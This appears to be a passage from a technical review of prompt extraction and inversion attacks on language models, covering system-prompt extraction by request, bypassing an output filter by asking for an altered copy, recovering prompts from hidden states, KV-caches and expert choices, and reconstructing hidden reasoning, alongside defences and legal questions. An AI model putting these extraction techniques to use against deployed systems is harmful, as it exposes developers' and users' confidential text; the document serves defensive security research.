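Asking a model for its system prompt usually recovers far more of it than inversion does, so an attacker who wants the exact wording will normally start by asking. Two studies allow a rough comparison because both tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on the Awesome collection of prompts. Asking recovered at least 90% of the tokens for 77% of the prompts. PILS, an inversion method that works from logprobs, reached an average token F1 of only 38 without extra training.

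Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their experiment apparently didn't test whether a deployed chatbot would repeat its instructions. Their inverter, Inv2A, did much better than 12 requests for the prompt, none of which recovered a single system prompt exactly. They placed each request after the text of an answer, and the original prompt seems not to have been in the model's context, so the model could only guess it.

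Inversion is more useful when a model refuses to repeat its instructions or when an attacker wants to avoid attention. A company can log requests for the system prompt and block whoever sends them. Output2prompt's ordinary questions are hard to spot this way. A filter that looks for copied text won't stop the answers either, because they don't have to contain any sentence from the prompt.

The attacker gives up precision in return. Inv2A recovered almost no system prompts exactly, but GPT-4o, which compared the prompts without running them, rated 94% of its reconstructions likely to produce similar outputs. That is serious for a developer who wants to stop competitors from copying a chatbot, but it would matter less to one protecting an access key. An inverter can't recover a random key from ordinary answers because the key doesn't affect their wording, though a direct request can reveal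 it.

Developers also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, partly to stop competitors from training models on it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write a full reasoning trace from a question, its answer and the short summary that some services show. For DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, the rebuilt traces had a token F1 of 53, compared with 35 for an untrained model's guesses. The researchers also rebuilt traces for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small Qwen model trained on these scored 32% on a set of science and mathematics problems, compared with 20% when trained on a weaker model's real traces. A rebuilt trace can be good training data, but it is only a plausible route to a known answer, so it can't show whether the hidden reasoning mentioned a secret or contained a mistake.

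### Can a developer protect a system prompt?

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its instructions secret. This defeated Morris and colleagues' requests to Llama 2 Chat, but more persistent attackers do better. Zheng and colleagues tested four leading models with known system prompts and found that an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. Describing the common kinds of attack in the system prompt lowered it by 18.4%, which would still leave a competitor with most of the content.

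An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested one that returned a blank whenever an answer shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It reduced extraction to zero on three models, including GPT-4, when the attacker asked for a plain copy. The researchers then asked for the prompt in an altered form that they could easily convert back. With the filter in place, this recovered almost no prompts from Alpaca 7B, 35% from a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model and 72% from the largest Llama 2 Chat model. The more capable models were better at following the instructions for altering the text, so this kind of filter may protect strong models least. It could also blank harmless answers that repeat a product name or slogan from the prompt.

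Against inversion, a developer could make the answers more random. Ye and colleagues tested this on user prompts and found that it did little:

| Sampling temperature | Inv2A: exact match | Inv2A: BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 35.4 |
| 1.0 | 7.0% | 34.8 |
| 2.0 | 4.6% | 30.1 |

Raising the temperature to 2.0 lowered BLEU by only about five points, though it would make many answers too erratic for a commercial product. Some randomness helps an attacker who can collect many answers, as output2prompt's results showed. Compressing the target model's weights to 4 bits gave no clear protection either.

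Adding random noise to the model's first layer protected the prompts better than raising the temperature did. But at the noise level that Ye and colleagues considered a reasonable balance, it also lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary answers by about 8%. A company using this defense would give every customer worse answers to hinder a few attackers. An attacker might also regain some of the lost accuracy by training a new inverter on the noisy model's answers.

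Another approach is to replace the system prompt with a version that works the same way but hides the original wording, as in ProxyPrompt, a 2025 method that Zheng and colleagues mention. This could protect names and phrases, but it would protect the business only if the stolen version didn't also work in a competitor's chatbot. Inversion is harder to prevent this way, because the chatbot behaves as before and its answers still reflect that behaviour.

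A developer could also give the model a decoy, a false prompt to reveal when someone asks for the real one. Attackers often judge an extraction by whether repeated attempts agree, and a decoy that the model always gives would pass that check. However, this defense works only if the model follows its instructions to give the decoy and withhold the real prompt, and attackers are good at getting models to ignore such instructions.

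The dependable way to protect a password is to keep it out of the prompt. OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, lists system prompt leakage as a separate entry in its 2025 risks for language model applications. As Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should not rely on it for security. Access keys and database passwords belong in ordinary software that acts on the model's behalf. If a chatbot needs to look up an order, for example, the model can call a separate program that holds the password and checks whether the customer may see the order. Customers get the same answers as before, and no attack on the prompt can reveal the password because the model never receives it.

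The same applies to important rules. In 2023, a user persuaded a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for a dollar. A price check outside the model would have caught this, however the system prompt was written. Serpa and colleagues recommend such fixed checks and advise against letting another language model be the only judge of an important decision.

Developers can't keep instructions about tone, expertise and how to approach a task out of the prompt, because the model needs them. Developers can make the prompt harder to extract, but would be wise to plan for its exposure. If they publish the prompt, as Anthropic did with a version of Claude 3's, extracting it reveals nothing new, and users can see which instructions the model has.

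### Inference split across several machines

Private user text faces a different risk when a model's layers are split among several participants. Systems such as PETALS, from Hugging Face and Yandex's research arm, do this because large models need more memory than most people's computers have. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the hidden states to the next participant, who runs more layers and passes the results on. The other participants don't receive the text itself, but they receive hidden states computed from it.

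Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested what a curious participant could learn. They divided Llama-65B among four participants and gave the attacker the last place, after 60 of the model's 80 layers. The attacker runs their own layers correctly, so the user notices nothing. The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker adjusts a set of vectors until the model turns them into hidden states close to the ones received. A penalty keeps each vector near the embeddings of real tokens.
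2. Working from left to right, the attacker shortlists the ten tokens nearest to each vector and the ten that a smaller Llama model considers most likely to come next. They run each candidate through the model and keep the one whose hidden state matches best.

The smaller model helps with common words such as "of", which Słowikowski and Majewski's search also tended to get wrong.

On 150 airline reviews, this attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in the right positions. A trained inverter similar to logit-to-text recovered 14.8%. The attack's accuracy was above 90% on medical and legal texts. It was still 85.4% on Guanaco-65B, a customized version of the model, when the attacker didn't know how the user had changed the earlier layers.

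The attack recovered only 66% of names and other key terms completely. This is roughly what one would expect from the token accuracy, since a name often consists of several tokens. If each token has an 88.4% chance of being right, a three-token name would come out perfectly about 69% of the time. But the attack tests at most 20 candidates per position, and SipIt, which keeps trying tokens until one matches, recovered short prompts perfectly. An attacker who used more computing time could therefore probably correct many of the errors.

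Ye and colleagues also use split inference to show why Inv2A could threaten users. In their scenario, the last participant tries to recover the prompt from only the finished answer. But that participant also receives hidden states and could use the far more accurate attack by Qu and colleagues, which is therefore the greater danger.

Qu and colleagues tested several defences and measured how much each damaged the model's text using perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. When they added a little noise to the hidden states, the attack still recovered 87.7% of tokens. Ten times as much noise reduced recovery to 79.5% but raised perplexity to 14.2, a sign of much worse text. Recovery stayed high when they rounded the hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits lowered it considerably but raised perplexity to 28.3.

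Noise and rounding work poorly because the remaining participants need much of the same information as the attacker. If two prompts' hidden states become indistinguishable, the model can't answer the prompts differently. Homomorphic encryption, which lets computers calculate with encrypted numbers, would avoid the problem but is far too slow for a large model. For now, someone with confidential text would do better to run a smaller model on their own computer than to share a large one with strangers.

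### Cached keys and values

A commercial provider runs the whole model itself but may store or move intermediate results. As the model reads a prompt, every attention layer computes two vectors for each token, called a key and a value. The server keeps these in a KV-cache so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every new token. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that providers usually encrypt the connection to the user but leave these caches unencrypted, even when sending them between machines.

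The researchers assumed that an attacker had both the cache and the model's weights, as the provider or someone who broke into its servers might. They tried three attacks. In the first layer, the keys and values are the token embeddings multiplied by known matrices, so the attacker can try to reverse the multiplication. In any layer, the attacker can try one token after another until they find one whose keys and values match the stored ones. The attacker can also load the cache into their own copy of the model and ask it to repeat the conversation. The same request reveals system prompts, and it works on a user's text because loading the cache makes that text part of the attacker's conversation.

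The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100. The attacks in the middle two rows used the last layer.

| Attack | Llama 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the multiplication | 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Trying tokens | 43.6 | 68.0 | 41.3 |
| Trying tokens, with the threshold set in advance | 100.0 | 99.4 | 55.2 |
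| Asking for a repetition | 68.7 | 31.5 | 42.1 |

The threshold is how close a match must be to count. An attacker who has studied the model on known texts can set it more accurately, which explains the jump in the third row.

Luo and colleagues argue that newer models resist the reversal attack because they compress the keys and values, so that many different inputs could produce the same ones. Llama 3.2 1B also compresses them, but the attack recovered nearly everything, probably because the attacker only has to consider the embeddings of about 128,000 real tokens rather than every possible input.

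Their defence, KV-Cloak, multiplies the cached numbers by secret matrices and shuffles the tokens within each block into a new order every time. The server can reverse these steps exactly. With KV-Cloak, no attack in their comparison scored above 7. Differential privacy, which adds random noise, performed much worse. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on two standard tests.

| Protection | MMLU (general knowledge) | SQuAD (reading comprehension) |
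|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 70.8% |
| KV-Cloak | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| Noise | 28.3% | 2.6% |

Even this much noise didn't reliably protect the text. On Llama 7B, the strongest version of the token search still scored 98.

KV-Cloak added only 0.45% to the time the model needed to read a prompt. Ordinary encryption nearly doubled that time in the same test, though neither method used optimized code, and specialized hardware can encrypt much faster.

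The security of KV-Cloak may depend on the block size. By Luo and colleagues' formula, working out the secret matrices by brute force takes about (*b*²*d* + *bd*²) × *b*! operations, where *b* is the number of tokens in a block and *d* is the length of each vector. They call this infeasible. With *b* = 16 and *d* = 128, the values for Llama 3.1 8B in their tests, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. It leaves out constant factors, but a group of modern graphics cards could perform that many. Blocks of 32 or 64 tokens, which they also tried, would require far more operations than an attacker could perform.

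Some attacks don't need a copy of the cache. If several customers share a cache, a prompt that begins the same way as someone else's gets a faster reply, so an attacker can test guesses by timing replies. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical on systems that store tokens in blocks of 16, because the attacker must guess a whole block at once. That is true of unpredictable text, but if the attacker knows the wording of a standard form and is missing only a date or a diagnosis, there may be few enough possibilities to try them all.

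Running a model on your own computer doesn't remove every risk either. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack by another program running on the same computer. The model looks up each token's embedding in a large table. Without special access rights, the other program can detect which part of the table the processor has just used and infer the token from that.

### What the choice of experts reveals

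Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The rest stay idle, which saves computing time. The choice of experts looks harmless because it is only a list of numbers, such as "3, 8, 17 and 30".

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered most of a text using only the lists of experts a model selected for each token. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They recorded its choices for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a decoder to predict the text from them. On new 32-token passages, the decoder identified 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler decoder that processed each token separately identified 63.1%, so the surrounding tokens helped considerably.

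This is possible because identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes at most 17.6 bits, and the expert choices can carry many more. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15.1 bits and all 24 layers up to 363. The router picks some combinations more often than others, and the measured figures for the layers sum to 206 bits. The layers also reveal some of the same information, so the true total is below 206.

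At 91.2% accuracy, only about 5% of 32-token passages would have no errors if the errors were independent. The test also gave the decoder an error-free record of the expert choices in every layer of the same model it had trained on. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't collect these choices from a running service. They cite MoEcho, a 2025 attack that inferred the experts from performance counters on a graphics card, and suggest that power use or radio emissions might also reveal them. If a system keeps each expert on a different machine, an attacker might only need to see which machines are busy.

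When Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded choices with random ones, recovery became less accurate but didn't stop. They recommend that providers protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself. Providers could also add dummy calculations, renumber the experts from time to time or make the router slightly random. All of these could slow the model down or worsen its answers, and the researchers didn't measure by how much. Providers could also avoid storing or sharing the choices, which has no downside for users but won't stop someone who measures the hardware.

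### Should the law treat hidden states as the user's text?

Nikolaou and colleagues describe hidden states as "the prompt in disguise". They argue that a company that stores or transmits these states is handling the user's exact words and should have the same legal duties as if it had kept the text. Otherwise, a company could delete a conversation at a user's request but keep the hidden states, which anyone with the model could use to rebuild it.

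In a 2024 paper that might seem to contradict this, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this argument concerns the training data. The weights combine traces of a huge number of texts, whereas the hidden states come from one particular prompt.

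Their argument is strongest when a company keeps the hidden states or cached keys and values for every token, because researchers have recovered text from both. It is weaker for a single hidden state from the end of a long text. That state is almost certainly unique to its prompt, but Badger's decoders recovered very little of the text from it.

The test for identifiability in European law is whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A mathematical guarantee that the prompt is recoverable in principle may not meet that standard. A working attack is much better evidence, particularly against a provider, which already has the model's weights and needs only to run the search.

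## Does inversion work on today's large models?

Researchers have recovered prompts from models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only when they had the hidden states. When they had only outputs, they mostly worked with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows the largest model of known size that they inverted directly with each main method.

| Method | Largest model | What the investigator needs | Prompts | Exact match on that model |
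|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues' search | Llama 2 70B | Weights and hidden states at every position | Reviews and similar texts | Not reported (up to 93% of tokens) |
| Decoding expert choices | gpt-oss-20b | The experts chosen in every layer | 32 tokens | Not reported (91% of tokens) |
| GPT-4o, shown four examples | Llama 2 13B | One answer | Messages to an assistant | 6.2% |
| SipIt | Llama 3.1 8B | Weights and hidden states at every position | 10 tokens | 100% |
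| PILS | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | About 4,200 logprobs per output token | Short instructions | 32.6% |
| Output2prompt | Llama 2 7B | 64 answers | Short instructions | 41.0% |
| Logit-to-text | Llama 2 7B | All logprobs for one token | Short instructions | 26.6% |
| Inv2A | Llama 2 7B Chat | Weights and one answer | Short instructions | 10.4% |
| SODA | Qwen 2.5 3B | Weights and logits | 5 random tokens | 42.4% |
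| PTP | Qwen3-0.6B | One answer | 25–30 tokens | Not comparable |

Some results for larger models come from inverters trained on a different model. Researchers tested logit-to-text on Llama 2 70B this way, output2prompt on GPT-4 and PTP on GPT-4o, and all three performed clearly worse after the switch. Inv2A transferred better. Ye and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 13B without retraining, and it still recovered 6.8% of prompts exactly.

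Nikolaou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B only for collisions and did not try to recover prompts from it. With 4-bit weights, the closest two hidden states in its last layer were 3.98 apart, compared with 2.28 in the 8B version. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models keep prompts further apart, because the 70B model's hidden state has 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096. Doubling the count would by itself raise a typical distance by a factor of √2, from 2.28 to about 3.2.

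### Model size and vocabulary

There is little evidence that size alone makes a model's prompts harder to recover. Qu and colleagues' attack on Llama-65B recovered 93.2% of tokens when it worked back through 16 layers and 87.5% when it worked back through 64. SipIt took only slightly longer when it started from a deep layer. SODA had similar success on GPT-2 Small and the much larger GPT-2 XL.

Skapars and colleagues note that they have not tested SODA on mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent large models.

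A larger vocabulary makes searches harder, and SipIt's work grew roughly in proportion to vocabulary size. But a larger vocabulary also contains more whole words, so a prompt in ordinary text takes fewer tokens, which partly offsets the extra work. Vocabulary size affects PILS less because the number of logprobs it needs depends on the size of the hidden state.

### Prompt length

Prompt length is a much clearer obstacle. SODA recovered most random prompts of up to four tokens from every model, but its success fell quickly on longer prompts. The table shows exact recovery from full logits.

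| Model | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 95.9% | 86.7% | 66.0% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, 85 million | 76.2% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 32.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 35.2% | 11.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 14.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

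Skapars and colleagues point out that success falls far more slowly than the number of possible prompts grows. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 152,000 for the Qwen models, but cut the success rate on the larger model by a factor of only five to seven. Even so, a method that fails on nine random tokens is far from able to recover a typical system prompt. Ordinary text is easier to recover, but the longest example SODA recovered had 17 tokens.

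Exact match is also harder to achieve on longer prompts, because one wrong token is enough to fail. If a method gets 93% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it will recover a 100-token prompt perfectly less than once in a thousand attempts. For a 4,000-token prompt, even 99.9% accuracy per token would give a perfect result only about 2% of the time.

An investigator can recover much more of a long prompt with access to more of the model's internal states. *Rep2Text* (2025) tried to reconstruct text from a single hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B, taken at the last token. Single-word overlap with the original fell from 46 out of 100 for 16-token texts to 30 for 128-token texts, and stayed at 30 for 256 tokens. Measures of word order and recovered names kept falling, but the general topic was usually still recognizable. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), which used more internal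 states, reports recovering sensitive prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. Its tests included medical dialogues and requests for help with code.

### Training that discourages repetition

Developers train chat models to answer a prompt instead of continuing or repeating it. This training defeats some attacks completely, such as the direct requests that worked on Llama 2 7B but failed on Llama 2 Chat.

Training a model for chat has mixed effects on inversion. With the same number of output steps, PILS recovered somewhat fewer held-out instructions from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. Nazir and colleagues found a much larger drop on Anthropic HH, from 35.4% to 9.9%, but an improvement on coding instructions. Suhail and colleagues found the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B easier to invert than the base version, and concluded that chat training helps inversion.

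Two opposite effects of chat training could explain these results. A chat model stays on the subject of the prompt, while a base model may wander off it, so the chat model's answers contain more clues about the prompt. This would make coding instructions easier to recover. But a chat model also refuses some requests, and refusals contain few clues, which would make the HH messages harder to recover.

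PILS did worse on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, but its Llama 3 inverter also had less training. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 3 itself is harder to invert. Instead of training an inverter, they showed GPT-4o four examples and asked it to guess prompts. On familiar kinds of prompts, its guesses had a BLEU score of 26.8 for Llama 2 7B and 29.5 for Llama 2 13B, but only 19.4 for Llama 3 8B and 15.3 for Qwen2 7B. If newer models' answers generally reveal less about their prompts, success rates on Llama 2 overstate how well inversion works on current models. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than their training.

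### Random answers and computing time

Commercial services usually sample their answers, which makes a search that has only the text less reliable. Suppose the original prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.3, and the model samples "Lyon". SODA's text loss for the original prompt is then 0.3 instead of zero. A different prompt that makes "Lyon" the top choice would have a lower loss, so the search could not identify the original prompt even after trying it.

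Raising the sampling temperature hurts trained inverters less because they learn from sampled answers. When Ye and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2.0, output2prompt's BLEU score fell only from 29.6 to 24.5, about the same drop as Inv2A's.

A full SODA search of 100,000 steps took up to 24.7 minutes per prompt on the larger Qwen model. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same search would take nearly ten hours on a 70-billion-parameter model.

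With a full set of hidden states, inverting even a long prompt takes a manageable amount of time. SipIt took about 55 seconds per token on Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, a 4,000-token prompt would take two and a half days on one graphics card, or somewhat longer because the model has more text to process at later positions.

Trained inverters need most of their computation up front. Nazir and colleagues recorded 16 steps of output for two million prompts, which took up more than 500 gigabytes. For a very large target model, generating the outputs would probably take more computation than training the inverter. Once the inverter is trained, each inversion requires only one run of a small model.

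### What commercial services return

An investigator's chances depend heavily on which logprobs, if any, a service returns. OpenAI has restricted access to them in several steps. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for text in the prompt around September 2023. Until then, an investigator could submit a candidate prompt with a chosen output and read the output's likelihood directly.

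In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack, which combined logit bias with logprobs. In March 2024, OpenAI changed its service so that a bias no longer affected which logprobs it returned. The bias still affected which token the model picked, so investigators could still use binary search, which is slower.

Finlayson and colleagues considered three defences:

- **Removing logprobs.** This is not enough in theory, because binary search doesn't need them. OpenAI seemed to be relying on the high cost of the search, but Finlayson and colleagues showed how to reduce it. Once someone has worked out the set of outputs that a model can produce, an investigator needs to search for only as many tokens as there are numbers in the hidden state. With their estimates for GPT-3.5, this would cut the cost of one full set of probabilities from about 2.7 million queries to 110,000.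 Anyone could reuse the initial work if its authors published it.
- **Removing logit bias.** This would work, since they knew of no way to recover the full probabilities without it. But developers use the setting for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.
- **Changing the model's design.** If the last layer did not limit the possible outputs, the shortcut would disappear. This would require a new kind of model.

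Skapars and colleagues list OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the companies whose documentation describes access to token probabilities. That list is partly out of date, because neither GPT-6 Astra nor the Gemini 3 series returns these probabilities. Outsiders get only text from these models, and SODA rarely recovers a prompt from text alone.

Open-weight models are only a partial exception. Anyone can run a copy and see all its logits, but only for prompts they already have. To invert an answer from someone else's server, they would still need that server's logits. Users may reveal information about those logits when they share screenshots. Skapars and colleagues show that OpenAI's Playground, a test page for developers, and llama.cpp, a program for running open models, can colour each token of an answer by its probability.

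### Hidden reasoning, documents and tools

Many current systems write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, search for documents, or call other programs. Skapars and colleagues argue that these additions do not change the problem, because the model still turns input text into output text, although retrieved documents can make the input longer. The definition of inversion does stay the same, but inversion becomes much harder in practice, and they did not test SODA on such systems.

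Hidden reasoning adds a second unknown. Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the reasoning and *y* the visible answer. The likelihood of the answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might have written:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

No search can compute this sum exactly. It could sample some chains of reasoning for each candidate prompt, but a chain may be thousands of tokens long, and gradients do not pass through the choice of a token. Logits help less than before, because the answer's logits depend on the reasoning as well as the prompt. Even the correct prompt will not reproduce them if the model generates different reasoning the second time.

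Retrieved documents can make a prompt much longer than the answer, which then holds too little information to reconstruct the whole prompt. Suppose a system adds 8,000 tokens of documents to a short question and writes a 300-token answer. If a token of the answer carries about as much information as a token of the prompt, the answer can contain at most 4% of the information in the prompt. An investigator who wants only the question may still recover it, since the answer will usually be about it. Recovering the documents would be impossible unless they are public and the answer contains enough clues to find them.

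Tool calls make candidate prompts hard to check. If an answer depended on a weather report or a customer's account, the investigator can't reproduce it without the same tool result. In a long conversation, the prompt for the latest answer includes all earlier messages, many of which may not have affected the answer.

The inverters and searches in the table that work from outputs were tested under none of these conditions, only on single prompts and answers that the model wrote directly. In the closest tests from 2026, Trace Inversion reconstructed questions, but with access to the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues obtained Claude Code's long system prompt by asking for it. Their result shows that a long prompt can leak from such a system, but not that anyone could work it out from ordinary answers.

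### Asking a stronger model to guess

Current systems have become harder to invert, but general-purpose models have become better at guessing prompts. In Ye and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 recovered 0.75% of user prompts exactly and GPT-4o recovered 4.3%. GPT-4o's rate was slightly higher than that of output2prompt, which had been trained on thousands of examples, though output2prompt had a higher BLEU score.

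GPT-4o did relatively better on unfamiliar prompts. The next table gives BLEU, then exact match, on Anthropic HH. The researchers trained output2prompt and Inv2A on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and did not retrain them for these targets.

| Target model | Output2prompt | GPT-4o, four examples | Inv2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 6.0 (0.5%) | 10.1 (1.1%) | 11.5 (0.8%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3 (0.4%) | 19.2 (2.5%) | 20.3 (1.3%) |
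| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 (0.6%) | 13.6 (1.4%) | 16.4 (1.9%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.4 (0.8%) | 29.6 (6.2%) | 30.4 (6.3%) |

GPT-4o beat output2prompt on every target and came close to Inv2A, which also uses a large language model to write the prompt. In terms of Bayes' rule, a general model has a better prior for unfamiliar prompts because it was trained on so many kinds of requests, but it lacks information about how the particular target responds.

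More elaborate prompting doesn't always help. Suhail and colleagues tested reverse prompt engineering, in which a language model repeatedly revises its guesses, on answers from Qwen3-0.6B. The recovered prompts had a BLEU of 2.4, compared with 63 for PTP. But the answers those prompts produced had an embedding similarity of 89 out of 100 to the original answers, about the same as for PTP. The method seems to have found prompts on the right subject but with quite different wording.

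Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested newer models on a related task. They asked 55 people to think of a question and write a short text in answer to it, by hand and in a classroom so that nobody could use a language model. This produced 335 texts. Four Gemini models then tried to infer each question from the text alone:

| Model | Average similarity to the true question | Guesses with similarity above 0.8 |
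|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.68 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.71 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 46% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 12 questions perfectly (4%), and the version with reasoning matched 30 (9%). The improvement is real but smaller than the averages may suggest. The writers had also made up two wrong but plausible questions for each text, which averaged 0.61 and 0.58 in similarity to the true one, so a guess that scores 0.68 may be little better than these wrong questions.

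Creanga and Dinu's comparison with people, who scored 0.66, doesn't support their conclusion that the models do better, because the human score seems to come from a different task, in which people chose the true question from three options. The experiment also used texts written by people, so it measures how well a model infers a writer's purpose, not how well it inverts another model. The results do suggest that newer models guess better, and Google has released further generations since Gemini 2.5.
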